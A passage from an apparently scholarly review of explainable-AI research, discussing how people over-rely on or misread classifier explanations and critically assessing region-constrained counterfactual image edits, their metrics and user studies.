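Kim and colleagues found that participants tended to believe the classifier, and they call this confirmation bias. But to exclude prior knowledge, they had hidden the class names and used bird species that few people can tell apart. The participants therefore had no belief about the bird that an explanation could confirm, and their tendency to believe the classifier is over-reliance. We also can't predict from it which cause a reader will pick, since someone who trusts the classifier completely can still attribute its decision to either the feathers or the head.

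People's trust doesn't seem to depend much on the quality of an explanation. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), even random or empty explanations can increase it. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, counterfactuals showed potential to reduce reliance on wrong outputs, though they took more mental effort and people rated them as less useful than feature importance scores.

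Ha and Kim combined several types of explanation with several ways of countering bias. Text raised trust more than pictures did, and giving people information in advance reduced the bias. But they call what they measured confirmation bias "toward AI systems", so this result too may be closer to over-reliance than to a preference for one cause.

Over-reliance on a system's explanations can even lead people to reject answers that over-reliance on the system itself would lead them to accept. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with answers and written explanations from a simulated chatbot. When the chatbot's answer was right, the students did significantly worse if the explanation was irrelevant to the puzzle. Anyone who just copied the answer would have been right either way, so unless the puzzles with irrelevant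 explanations happened to be harder, those explanations must have led some students to reject a right answer. The students' confidence did not fall significantly (p = 0.086), but 22 people are too few to rule out a real drop.

Rosbach and colleagues also found over-reliance. In half of the trials the experts had a ten-second timer, which the researchers expected to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the experts followed the AI more closely in general, and it mattered less whether the AI's figure was near their own. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that under time pressure, automation bias, the habit of following a machine without checking, outweighed confirmation bias. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) analyses the same kind of task entirely in terms of automation bias.

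### Do first impressions last?

Anchoring means giving too much weight to whatever came first. Experiments by Nourani and colleagues (2021) suggested that anchoring affects how people use explanations. People who saw early successes came to rely on the system too much, and those who saw early failures underestimated it. An earlier experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found no effect of order.

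In 2026, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

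In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the classifier's boxes were correct for every participant. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, the first group's own boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early failures had made people slightly less willing to go along with the classifier when they were unsure. They don't seem to have noticed this, because all three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically afterwards.

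The second experiment tested whether such impressions carry over from one session to the next. Another 354 people, in three groups, completed a first session in which 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct. The researchers then told everyone that the classifier was being updated with users' feedback, and gave all three groups the same second session. This time the groups agreed with the classifier to almost the same extent, with average overlaps of 63%, 62% and 61%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after an update. This was sensible, since the participants believed that the classifier had changed, but the experiment can't show whether the first impression would have faded without the announcement.

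These impressions were about how reliable a classifier is, whereas a reader of the jay edit has to decide between causes. The participants could also check each box by looking for the face. The order of the errors mattered mainly when the face was hard to find, so first impressions could have a larger effect on readers of entangled edits, who can't separate the feathers from the head by looking more closely.

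## Do readers carry the classifier's pattern over to the world?

Two experiments about salaries suggest that readers do, at least a little. A counterfactual explanation shows that changing a feature changes the classifier's prediction. Changing the feature often wouldn't change the outcome itself, but people who read such explanations became more willing to act as if it would.

### Cough drops and infection

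*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses a classifier to estimate which visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, and the classifier would then rate her as low-risk even though she would be just as infected as before.

The classifier needn't be at fault. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 visitors are infected, and that 80 of the infected and 90 of the others have a cough. Of the 170 visitors who cough, 47% are infected, compared with 2.4% of the 830 who don't. A classifier that knows only about coughs can do no better than output these two figures. It would indeed have given a coughing visitor a score of 2.4% if she hadn't coughed. But if cough drops stopped all 170 from coughing, 80 of them would still be infected.

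In Pearl's notation, P(infected | no cough) is the share of infected people among visitors who happen not to cough, which is 2.4%. P(infected | do(no cough)) is the share of all visitors who would be infected if somebody stopped everyone's cough. That share is 10%, the same as if nobody had intervened. A classifier trained on ordinary records learns the first kind of probability, but advice about what to do requires the second.

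König and colleagues call an action "gaming" if it changes the prediction without improving the real situation. The hospital could prevent gaming by ignoring symptoms, but it would lose a good predictor. They also point out that people want explanations for different purposes. The counterfactual about the cough is useful to somebody contesting a decision, who needs to know what the classifier relied on, but useless to somebody who wants to avoid infecting a patient.

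Readers could make the same mistake with loans. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant she would get a loan if her account balance were $14,000 instead of $4,000. If she borrowed $10,000 from her brother until the bank had decided, the bank's program might well accept her, but she would be no better able to repay the loan.

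### Office plants and salaries

People have some reason to hear a counterfactual as a causal claim, because they use counterfactuals to work out causes in everyday life. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) gives the example of a runner who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, then loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another without this side effect, because they can then imagine her taking that one and running better.

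Tešić and Hahn tested whether people also do this with a program's predictions. In their first experiment, 93 people from the UK and Ireland considered nine factors when advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Two factors, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, plausibly affect pay. Others, such as an office plant or a smart watch, seem irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

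A control group of 30 people answered questions about these factors without hearing of any AI system. Another 31 were told that an AI system used the factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers made up these explanations for the experiment. Each one mentioned a single factor, so nobody could confuse that factor with an incidental change.

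For every factor, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how far they expected people with the factor to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to try to raise his salary. The recommendation was the measure of causal belief, because someone can reasonably expect people in penthouses to be rich without advising Tom to rent one.

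Participants who had read counterfactuals made stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both), while learning only the prediction made no significant difference (p = 0.74). The effect of the counterfactuals was small (η² = 0.03). It didn't appear for the degree and the sector, possibly because people recommended these strongly anyway, but came from the other seven factors, few of which look like plausible ways to get a pay rise.

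Compared with the control group, both groups that knew about the system expected the factors to be better predictors of salary, but the counterfactuals made no significant further difference (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed beliefs about causes without changing beliefs about prediction. They are probably right, but they report no direct comparison of the two effects, and a significant difference on one question and a non-significant difference on another don't show that the effects differ.

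It is also unclear whether the counterfactual form caused the effect. People who saw only the prediction were told that they didn't know how important each factor was to the system. People who read counterfactuals learned that each factor could flip the prediction by itself. A bar chart of important factors might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

### A note about correlation

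The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants, but half of each group also saw a note. For people who read counterfactuals, the note explained that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations also described these correlations. The note appeared on its own page and again before the questions.

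Without the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone. With the note, people who read counterfactuals made weaker recommendations than those who read them without it (p = 0.01), and no longer differed significantly from people who saw only the prediction.

In Tešić and Hahn's pairwise comparisons, people who saw both the counterfactuals and the note still made stronger recommendations than the control groups, who hadn't heard of an AI system (p = 0.002 or lower). The note also had no significant effect on people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.39). It seems to have removed the effect that the counterfactuals added, but not the effect of hearing that an AI system uses a factor.

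Recommendations also fell for almost all nine factors. An ideal warning would have lowered recommendations for office plants but not for degrees, which probably do raise pay. But a general warning about correlation doesn't tell readers which factors are causes, so it can just make them more cautious about everything. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they had read the warning twice.

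Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be larger for topics people know less about. They also suggest that explanations with several factors might shift beliefs less, because simple explanations tend to be more convincing. If so, an edited photograph with many changes could be less misleading about the world than a sentence about one factor, but neither experiment used pictures.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

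Carrying a program's pattern over to the world is not a mistake if the program uses real causes. For example, in *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) studied a simulated app that used a standard formula to predict whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. Since drinking less lowers blood alcohol, participants who understood the app would also learn something true about drinking.

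The 127 participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases. After each one, they saw the right answer with an explanation that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five, while the causal group might read that he was over the limit because he drank five. The control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's decision in 40 new cases without feedback, and rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app afterward.

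| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group did better than the control group (p = 0.003), but only by about four correct answers out of 80. It was not significantly more accurate than the causal group (p = 0.245), yet it was much more satisfied and trusting. How much people liked an explanation was therefore a poor guide to how much they learned from it.

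The people who saw counterfactuals didn't give significantly higher satisfaction or trust ratings than the control group either, so this result doesn't show that counterfactuals gave them a false sense of understanding. Instead, the causal explanations were unpopular, perhaps because they repeated a number that participants could already see. Warren and colleagues describe a clearer example of false understanding from an earlier study of a simulated insulin app. People who saw explanations in the form of contrasting rules felt that they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation, but they predicted its output no better and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

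The kind of feature mattered more than the kind of explanation. Participants did better on the categorical features (gender and a full or empty stomach) than on the continuous ones (units of alcohol, weight and drinking time). Between the two phases they improved only on the categorical features, whichever explanation they had seen. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters. Gender had two values, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60. A counterfactual that changes "full" to "empty" covers every possibility, but one that changes 75 kg to 80 kg shows only that the prediction for that person changes somewhere between those weights.

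### A biased hiring program

People might also adopt a program's pattern in their own decisions without stating a belief about causes. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked participants to play hiring managers and choose between two candidates 60 times. For each candidate, participants saw an AI-generated photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again.

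In each set of 20 pairs, 14 consisted of a man and a woman. For these pairs, the assistant always recommended the woman in two of the four groups and always recommended the man in the other two. One group of each kind also saw a counterfactual, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been higher. After excluding people who gave contradictory or careless answers, Kuhl and Bush had 294 participants.

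Participants followed the recommendations about 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable. The counterfactuals did not significantly change how often they did so (p = 0.123) or how much they trusted the assistant (p = 0.382). Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias.

To test whether people had adopted the assistant's bias, the researchers compared how often each person chose the man before and after working with it. They used only pairs with equal total scores, which left 130 people. People who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted away from it (p = 0.003 for the interaction). Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, and that this may have happened unconsciously.

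The reversal needs confirmation. The interaction shows that explanations changed how people responded to the assistant's bias, but Kuhl and Bush report no test of whether each group's shift differed from zero. Each participant's measured bias in each phase is also probably based on only one or two decisions, because the difference in total scores within a pair had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so only about one pair in 12 should have been tied.

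The counterfactuals in this study were also false. The assistant chose by gender in every mixed pair, so more education would not have helped candidate B. Anyone who believed the explanation would have concluded that the assistant took education into account, which is a mistake about the program rather than the world. The study therefore shows what can happen when a plausible but false explanation hides a biased rule, but not how people respond to a correct counterfactual that reveals one, such as "the program would have recommended B if B had been a man".

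### Right answers with wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested more directly whether people learn false things about the world from a program's explanations. Instead of counterfactuals, they used short written justifications by GPT-4o, a large language model, for its classification of a building as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

The 160 participants classified six photographs alone, 12 with the help given to their group, and then six more alone. The AI's answer was always right. One group also saw correct explanations, and another saw incorrect ones, which pointed to things visible in the photograph but described features of a different style. At the end, the participants described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness.

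| Help in the main task | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm from incorrect explanations a misinformation effect, but the evidence that this harm lasts is weak. When participants worked alone afterwards, those who had seen incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse than those who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.085) or only the answers (p = 0.356). They described the styles significantly worse than the answer-only group did (p = 0.046), but not significantly worse than people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.104) or had received no help.

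Even so, the descriptions suggest that people have little reason to doubt a program's explanations when it keeps giving right answers. Participants with wrong explanations still classified 86% of the buildings correctly while they had help, so their results gave them almost no sign that they were learning the wrong features. Readers of correct counterfactuals from an accurate classifier are in a similar position if the features it uses aren't causes.

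### When is a predictive pattern evidence of a cause?

Tešić and Hahn call the change in their participants' beliefs unjustified. One could object that an accurate classifier has found a real pattern, and that such patterns sometimes exist because one thing causes another. On this view, someone who learns that office plants predict salaries should think it slightly more likely that plants raise salaries.

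The objection is correct, but it justifies only a small change. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that office plants raise pay, a 20% chance that plants and pay go together for some other reason, such as well-paid people being more likely to have offices, and a 79% chance that the two are unrelated. If she learns that an accurate classifier relies on plants, she can rule out that they are unrelated. The chance that plants raise pay then rises from 1% to about 5%, and the chance that the two go together for another reason rises from 20% to about 95%. She should now strongly expect plant owners to earn more, but she still shouldn't tell Tom to buy a plant.

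Participants who read counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than people who knew only the prediction, but did not expect the factors to predict salaries significantly better. They had no information about how accurate the system was.

A feature can predict an outcome because it affects the outcome, because the outcome affects it, or because something else affects both. A predictive pattern is good evidence of a cause to the extent that the reader can rule out the other two explanations. Tom's current salary can't have affected a degree he finished ten years ago, but his family's wealth could have affected both. An experiment that assigns the feature at random rules out both alternatives. König and colleagues show that data collected without an experiment can be enough to estimate the effect of an action on a group of similar people, if one already knows which variables affect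 which and if no unrecorded variable affects several of them.

Making the classifier more accurate doesn't help with this, as the cough example shows. A feature that the classifier ignores may still have an effect in the world. Tešić and Hahn note that training methods that keep a model simple can leave out real causes or reduce their weight.

Another way to test the pattern is to see whether it still holds when people act on it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts which applicants are qualified software engineers. Its classifier has learned that qualified people often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers, but GitHub activity is a result of being a good engineer, and free tools can fake it with automatic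 daily updates.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants with high activity are qualified, and 300 rejected applicants, 30 of them qualified, start using such a tool. Now 400 applicants have high activity, and only 110 of them, or 27.5%, are qualified. Once the company retrains its classifier, high activity alone will no longer get anyone an interview. If the 300 had earned the degree instead, and 80% of them had become qualified as a result, the degree would predict qualification as well as before.

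König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice stays valid after retraining if applicants who followed it are as likely to be qualified as others who now have the same features. Faked activity fails this condition, because applicants who fake it are less likely to be qualified than others with the same activity. In their simulations, standard counterfactual explanations often gave advice that stopped working after retraining, while the advice from a method that recommends changing only the causes of being qualified kept working in a wide range of settings.

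Nobody can run such a test on most medical images, but a counterfactual can still suggest what to investigate. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes work by Lang and colleagues (2024), who trained classifiers on eye photographs and chest X-rays and used an image generator to show which visual features went with the predictions. They used these features to form hypotheses for experts from several disciplines to examine. The review notes that the method was not designed to infer causes and that social and cultural factors could complicate the results. For example, if a generated image showed a change around the eye that predicted a disease, the change could be an early sign of the disease, an effect of treatment, or just more common in the groups that get the disease most often.

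## Does limiting the edit to one region make the conclusion safe?

If an edit changes only the jay's feathers and the classifier's answer becomes "bulbul", neither the branch nor the caption can have caused the switch, because both are the same in the two photographs. Ruling out the rest of the picture is useful, but it doesn't justify the claim by Sobieski and colleagues that one can then "state with certainty" that the new prediction rests on the modified feathers. Several properties of the feathers can change together, and edits to almost any part of a photograph can flip the decision.

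### Filling a hole in the photograph

Sobieski and colleagues treat the edit as inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. Given an original image x*, a classifier and a target class, their program looks for a realistic image x that the classifier assigns to the target class and that satisfies

(1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x*

Here R is a grid with 1 at each pixel inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. Outside the region, 1 − R is 1, so x must equal x*. Inside it, 1 − R is 0, so the condition holds for any values of x. The condition therefore rules out any change to the branch, which the distance penalties of earlier methods only discourage.

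The program fills the hole with a Schrödinger bridge, a process that gradually turns images of one kind into images of another. Earlier diffusion methods add noise to the whole photograph, but the bridge starts from a photograph with noise only inside the region, so the classifier receives a mostly clean picture from the beginning. A network trained on pairs of damaged and intact photographs repairs the region in 100 steps.

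At each step, the network estimates the finished picture x̂₀, and the program computes the classifier's gradient g towards the target class. It then combines the two:

xₙ₋₁ = μ x̂₀ + (1 − μ)(xₙ + s g)

where xₙ is the current picture, s sets the strength of the classifier's influence, and μ rises towards 1 as the process goes on. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.2, the network's estimate for it is 0.6, s g is 0.04 and μ is 0.25. The new value is 0.33, compared with 0.30 without the classifier. Near the end, when μ might be 0.9, the same push adds only 0.004. Sobieski and colleagues let the classifier's influence fade like this partly to avoid adversarial changes.

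They added four corrections to deal with the classifier's noisy gradients. They measured realism by FID (lower is better) on about 2,000 pictures of zebras and sorrels.

| Version of the method | FID |
|---|---|
| Gradient computed on the half-filled picture | 46.4 |
| Gradient computed on the estimate of the finished picture | 27.5 |
| Gradients also smoothed over successive steps | 23.1 |
| Gradients also divided by the size of the first one | 20.2 |
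| Process also started from a partly noisy original | 16.1 |

The last correction leaves some of the animal's original pixels showing through the noise. The program then keeps more of the original content and makes subtler changes, which must account for some of the improvement in FID.

### Three ways to choose the region

By default, a program chooses the region. Integrated Gradients, an existing technique, scores every pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output. The highest-scoring pixels are usually scattered, so Sobieski and colleagues divide the image into small square cells, add up the scores in each cell, ignoring their signs, and keep the cells with the highest totals until they cover a chosen share of the image. In a photograph of a squirrel, a region covering 5% of the image fell entirely on the head.

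In tests on zebras and sorrels, edits made using 11 scoring techniques flipped between 86.0% and 98.4% of decisions, depending on the technique. Integrated Gradients gave the most balanced results overall. This is a good reason to use it for making edits, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on the regions it picks.

A second program can select a whole object from a typed description, so typing "lemon" selects only the lemons. Limiting the edit to the selected region also prevents the image generator from altering surrounding things that it draws badly. In one photograph, restricting the edit to a snake prevented the generator from spoiling anything around it.

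Finally, the user can paint a region with a brush. Sobieski and colleagues used this method to turn one of two cucumbers into a zucchini. The classifier's answer changed to "zucchini" even though the other cucumber was unchanged. They also got an arctic fox classified as a red fox by changing either its ears and muzzle or its paws and stomach.

### How much of the improvement comes from untouched pixels?

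The main tests used three pairs of similar animals and regions covering 10% of the image. COUT rewards compact edits, and higher scores are better.

| Pair | Best earlier FID | FID with a region | Best earlier COUT | COUT with a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 33.1 | 8.0 | −0.06 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 46.9 | 17.2 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 46.6 | 23.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

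The edits flipped 94.7% of the zebra and sorrel decisions and 100% of the others. These are large improvements, but Sobieski and colleagues warn that preserving so much of the original may skew scores such as FID. When the region covers 10% of the picture, the other 90% is still the original photograph. sFID only partly fixes this, because untouched pixels look realistic in any comparison.

Their results suggest that the effect is large. When the region covered the whole animal, FID was 32.8 for zebras and sorrels, almost the same as the best earlier method, and 52.0 for the cats, which is worse. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the higher values mainly to the difficulty of redrawing complex objects and to the smaller number of pictures in this test. Besides the untouched pixels, the bridge itself evidently helps. When the researchers gave automatically chosen regions to three other inpainting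 methods, the best of these had an FID of 42.5 on zebras and sorrels.

A small region also raises COUT almost automatically. Suppose the program that calculates COUT copies the edit into the original in ten batches, each holding a tenth of the image's pixels. If only a tenth of the pixels changed, the whole edit is in place after one batch. If the edit moves all the classifier's probability from one class to the other, COUT is 0.90, however many properties changed inside the region. A high value confirms that the edit is compact, which the researchers had already required by fixing the region.

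### Regions that change during the edit

A region fixed in advance may not fit the change needed to flip the classifier's decision. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed regions can't follow a change such as a new facial expression, which alters different parts of the face as it develops. Its method chooses the region again at every step, taking the 5% or 10% of pixels where the classifier's gradient is strongest.

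*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also updates the region at each step, but edits a compressed encoding of the picture. This is faster, but decoding can alter pixels all over the image, so the method pastes the original pixels back outside the final region. Tests without this step found small differences in the background, which the pasting removes by construction. Zeng and colleagues point out that an unchanged background doesn't show that the region is the right one, or that the join at its edge is smooth.

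In October 2026, their comparison still showed the method of Sobieski and colleagues with the best FID for zebras and sorrels, 8.0 against 24.3 for the new method. The new method flipped more decisions (99.9% against 94.7%), and its edits stayed closer to the originals, with an S³ of 0.96 against 0.88.

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (Carlyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure without a diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses the photograph, and the program edits the encoding until the classifier's decision flips, or for at most 25 steps. It adds up the gradients from these steps, which show where the classifier influenced the edit most. It then blurs the result, drops the low values, and limits a second edit of the encoding to the region that remains. The second edit stops when the decision flips or after 500 steps.

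On 100 pictures of zebras and sorrels, limiting the second edit in this way raised COUT from 0.56 to 0.81 and S³ from 0.74 to 0.95, while the flip rate fell only from 100% to 99%. The results are also another reason to be cautious about FID. The version that changed pixels directly, inside a region chosen by Integrated Gradients, had the best FID of all, 26.8 against 48.6 for the full method. But its COUT was only 0.07, and Carlyn and colleagues report obvious artefacts in edits made directly to pixels.

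They also tried to limit how many properties change by penalising edits that altered many features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an image using a few active features out of a large set. The penalty raised COUT on three of four tasks about smiling and age in portraits and slightly lowered it on the fourth. With the penalty, COUT was a little higher than that of Sobieski and colleagues on two tasks (0.88 against 0.83 and 0.82 against 0.81) and clearly lower on the other two.

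The penalty addresses a problem that limiting the edit to one region can't prevent, which is that several properties can change in the same place. It is hard to tell how well the penalty works for a human reader, because COUT counts pixels and the features of a sparse autoencoder needn't match the properties people would name. In one of the paper's examples of the basic method, an Egyptian cat loses its spots and gains fluffy fur. Both changes are on the cat's coat, and the picture doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough to change the classification.

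The boundary is also less strict than in Sobieski and colleagues' method. The region has soft edges and applies to the encoding, which a decoder turns back into a complete picture. Small changes can therefore appear outside the region. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by pasting the original pixels back.

When the program chooses which region to edit, the reader learns where an edit changed the classifier's decision. To find out whether editing the jay's head alone can change it, the reader has to restrict the edit to the head beforehand.

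### A feathers-only edit of the jay

In the invented example, the classifier answers "bulbul" at 3 points, and the new feathers in the original edit were worth only 2. A program that can change only the feathers has to make them more bulbul-like until they are worth 3. Suppose it makes three changes: a new colour worth 2 points, a new pattern worth 1 and a slightly different outline worth nothing.

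The classifier's answer changes to "bulbul", and the reader can rule out the head, branch and caption as causes of the change. The picture also proves that the answer can change while all three stay the same. An unconstrained edit could not have shown either point.

But limiting the edit to one region only reduces the problem. The changes to colour and pattern are both needed to change the answer, and the change to the outline is not, but the picture shows only that the three together are enough. A reader who expected colour to matter may conclude that it was responsible, although the new colour alone scores 2 and leaves the answer at "jay", while another who notices the outline may attribute the new answer to that.

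Limiting the edit to one region does leave fewer combinations of changes to test. An unconstrained edit that changed the head, branch and caption as well as the same three properties of the feathers would make six changes, which can be combined in 63 ways. The limited edit makes only the three changes to the feathers, which can be combined in seven ways, so a reader who can request more edits could test them all. But this requires a tool that can change the colour while keeping the pattern, and limiting the edit to a region can't separate the two because they occupy the same pixels.

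The feathers account for the *difference* between the two predictions, but each prediction depends on the whole photograph, so even saying that the new prediction rests on the feathers is too strong. Sobieski and colleagues make this point in an appendix, using an edit to the head. The edit might add, for instance, a red eye that influences the classifier only in combination with other features already in the photograph. It would then be wrong to conclude that the new head is exclusively responsible for the new prediction.

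A red eye might add 3 points to the bulbul score when the feathers are dark and nothing when they are pale. The head-only edit would then change this photograph's classification from jay to bulbul but have no effect on a paler bird, though a reader might expect it to work on any jay. Limiting the edit to the head guarantees that the feathers didn't change, but the eye's effect can still depend on them.

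### Almost any region can flip the decision

Sobieski and colleagues also tested regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. They paired photographs at random with irregular shapes covering 10% to 20% of the image, and let the program change only the area inside the shape. It still flipped 87.6% of decisions about zebras and sorrels, 96.6% for cheetahs and cougars, and 96.9% for the two breeds of cat. With shapes covering 20% to 30%, it flipped between 92.2% and 99.6%.

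Sobieski and colleagues take these numbers as evidence that the method is versatile, since it succeeds even with limited access to the important pixels. But because edits to nearly every region produce a flip, someone reading an explanation can learn little from a flip about any one region. When Integrated Gradients chose regions covering 20% of the image, the flip rate for zebras and sorrels was 97.4%, compared with the 87.6% for random shapes. If a reader initially thinks her region is equally likely to be an important one of this kind or an arbitrary one, a flip should raise the probability that it is important from 50% to about 53%. The random shapes were also somewhat smaller on average, which may explain part of this slight difference.

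These shapes often overlapped the animal, and in the examples Sobieski and colleagues show, the program mostly changed the overlap and left the sky and background alone. The random regions may therefore have been relevant. A further test partly addresses this concern. The researchers discarded the scores of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked in the top 70% and chose regions using the remaining scores. Edits to these regions, which covered 10% of the image, still flipped 79.2% of decisions for zebras and sorrels, 95.7% for cheetahs and cougars, and 94.2% for cats. The regions consisted of small cells, so some may have contained a few important pixels, but they can't have contained many.

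FID was also better in this test, at 3.9 for zebras and sorrels, compared with 8.0 when the edit was limited to the important regions. Sobieski and colleagues attribute this to the program changing more of the background. An edit can therefore look more realistic while showing less about what the classifier normally uses.

A failed flip would change the reader's estimate more than a successful one. In the same comparison, important regions failed 2.6% of the time and random ones 12.4%, so a failure should lower her probability that the region is important from 50% to about 17%. But a failure doesn't prove that the classifier ignores a feature. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a classifier that relies on both hair colour and sex. When an edit changes only one of them, the other still points to the original class, and the decision flips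 about half the time.

The ease of flipping may also mean that some edits work through patterns people can't see. Sobieski and colleagues ran their method on nine other classifiers with the same settings. It flipped at least 83.6% of decisions for eight of them, but only 36.2% for a network trained to resist adversarial examples. They think settings chosen for this network could easily improve the result. They may be right, but the rate could also be lower because edits to ordinary classifiers partly rely on faint patterns that this network learned to ignore. Limiting the edit to one region confines such patterns to that region but doesn't prevent them.

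Finding out what drove the original decision requires a different test. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) looks for a minimal set of original pixels that keeps the classification when a mask covers everything else. If the jay's head passes, it was sufficient for "jay", even if editing the feathers can change the classification to "bulbul". A weakness of this test is that a bird's head surrounded by blank pixels is not an ordinary photograph.

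### Does choosing the region invite confirmation bias?

A reader who suspects that the classifier relies on the feathers will naturally paint the feathers. The decision will almost certainly flip, which will seem to confirm the suspicion. If the same reader had suspected the head, painting the head would probably have flipped the decision too, as it did for the real jay.

The reader is much like Wason's student, whose guess was much narrower than the true rule. The reader guesses that changes to the feathers flip the decision, when in fact changes to most regions do. They could paint the feathers in 20 photographs and get 20 flips without learning that changing the head would also have flipped the decision.

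As with the original edit, the more useful test is to protect the feathers and let other things change. The brush makes this easy to request, an advantage over unconstrained methods, but the program can't always do it. Its network was trained to fill holes covering 20% to 30% of a picture, and it performs worse above about 40% to 45%. "Everything except the feathers" usually covers more than that, so the reader would have to paint the head and part of the branch instead.

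Sobieski and colleagues used the brush to look for alternatives and found that editing either the paws or the snout could change the classifier's decision from cat to tiger. But they were exploring their own method and already knew that one decision can have many counterfactuals. Nobody seems to have recorded which regions other people paint, or whether they stop after the first edit that changes the decision.

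Letting a program choose the region doesn't remove the problem either. Selecting an object by name assumes that the object is what matters. If the classifier relies on a certain style of caption, someone who types "jay" will get realistic edits of the bird, and the caption will never change. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may use spurious features that an edit leaves unchanged. The constraint can even make these features harder to discover. The unconstrained edit of the jay was confusing, but it altered the caption, and a suspicious reader might have investigated that change.

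Limiting the edit to one region works well for testing a suspicion about something that occupies its own part of the image. The radiologist who suspected that a classifier was responding to chest tubes could restrict the edit to the tube. If removing only the tube changed the prediction, and similar edits elsewhere in the X-ray usually didn't, that would be good evidence that the classifier was responding to the tube. It still wouldn't show anything about what causes a collapsed lung, because limiting the edit to a region doesn't justify drawing conclusions about the world from the classifier's behavior.

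### Two user studies

The conference version of the paper adds two small user studies that were not in the 2024 preprint. In one, 15 people with a master's-level background in machine learning compared region-constrained and unconstrained edits of the same photographs, along with maps of how each edit differed from the original. Thirteen of them (86.6%) chose the constrained edits as more useful for understanding the classifier's decisions, mostly because they found the changes more localised, easier to interpret and closer to human intuition.

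The same people then saw how a user could paint a region, and could provide one themselves. Fourteen of them (93.3%) said this might help them understand the classifier better than looking at a finished edit.

The constrained edits came from the figures in the main part of the paper, where researchers usually show examples that work well. The unconstrained edits came from DVCE, the earlier method with the best scores. Even with a fairer selection, the questions would measure only what people prefer. In the experiment with the drink-driving app, satisfaction was a poor measure of how much people had learned.

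The other study asked 11 different people, with similar training, about five photographs that the classifier had got wrong. For each photograph, they saw the wrong class and the right class, with example pictures of both from the web, and then the automatically chosen region and a series of edits that corrected the decision. When the researchers asked whether participants could identify the features whose absence had caused the mistake, 80.02% of answers were positive on average. At the end, 10 of the 11 people (90.9%) said that such edits can show which features were missing, 10 said that they better understood the mistakes, and all 11 called the edits a useful tool.

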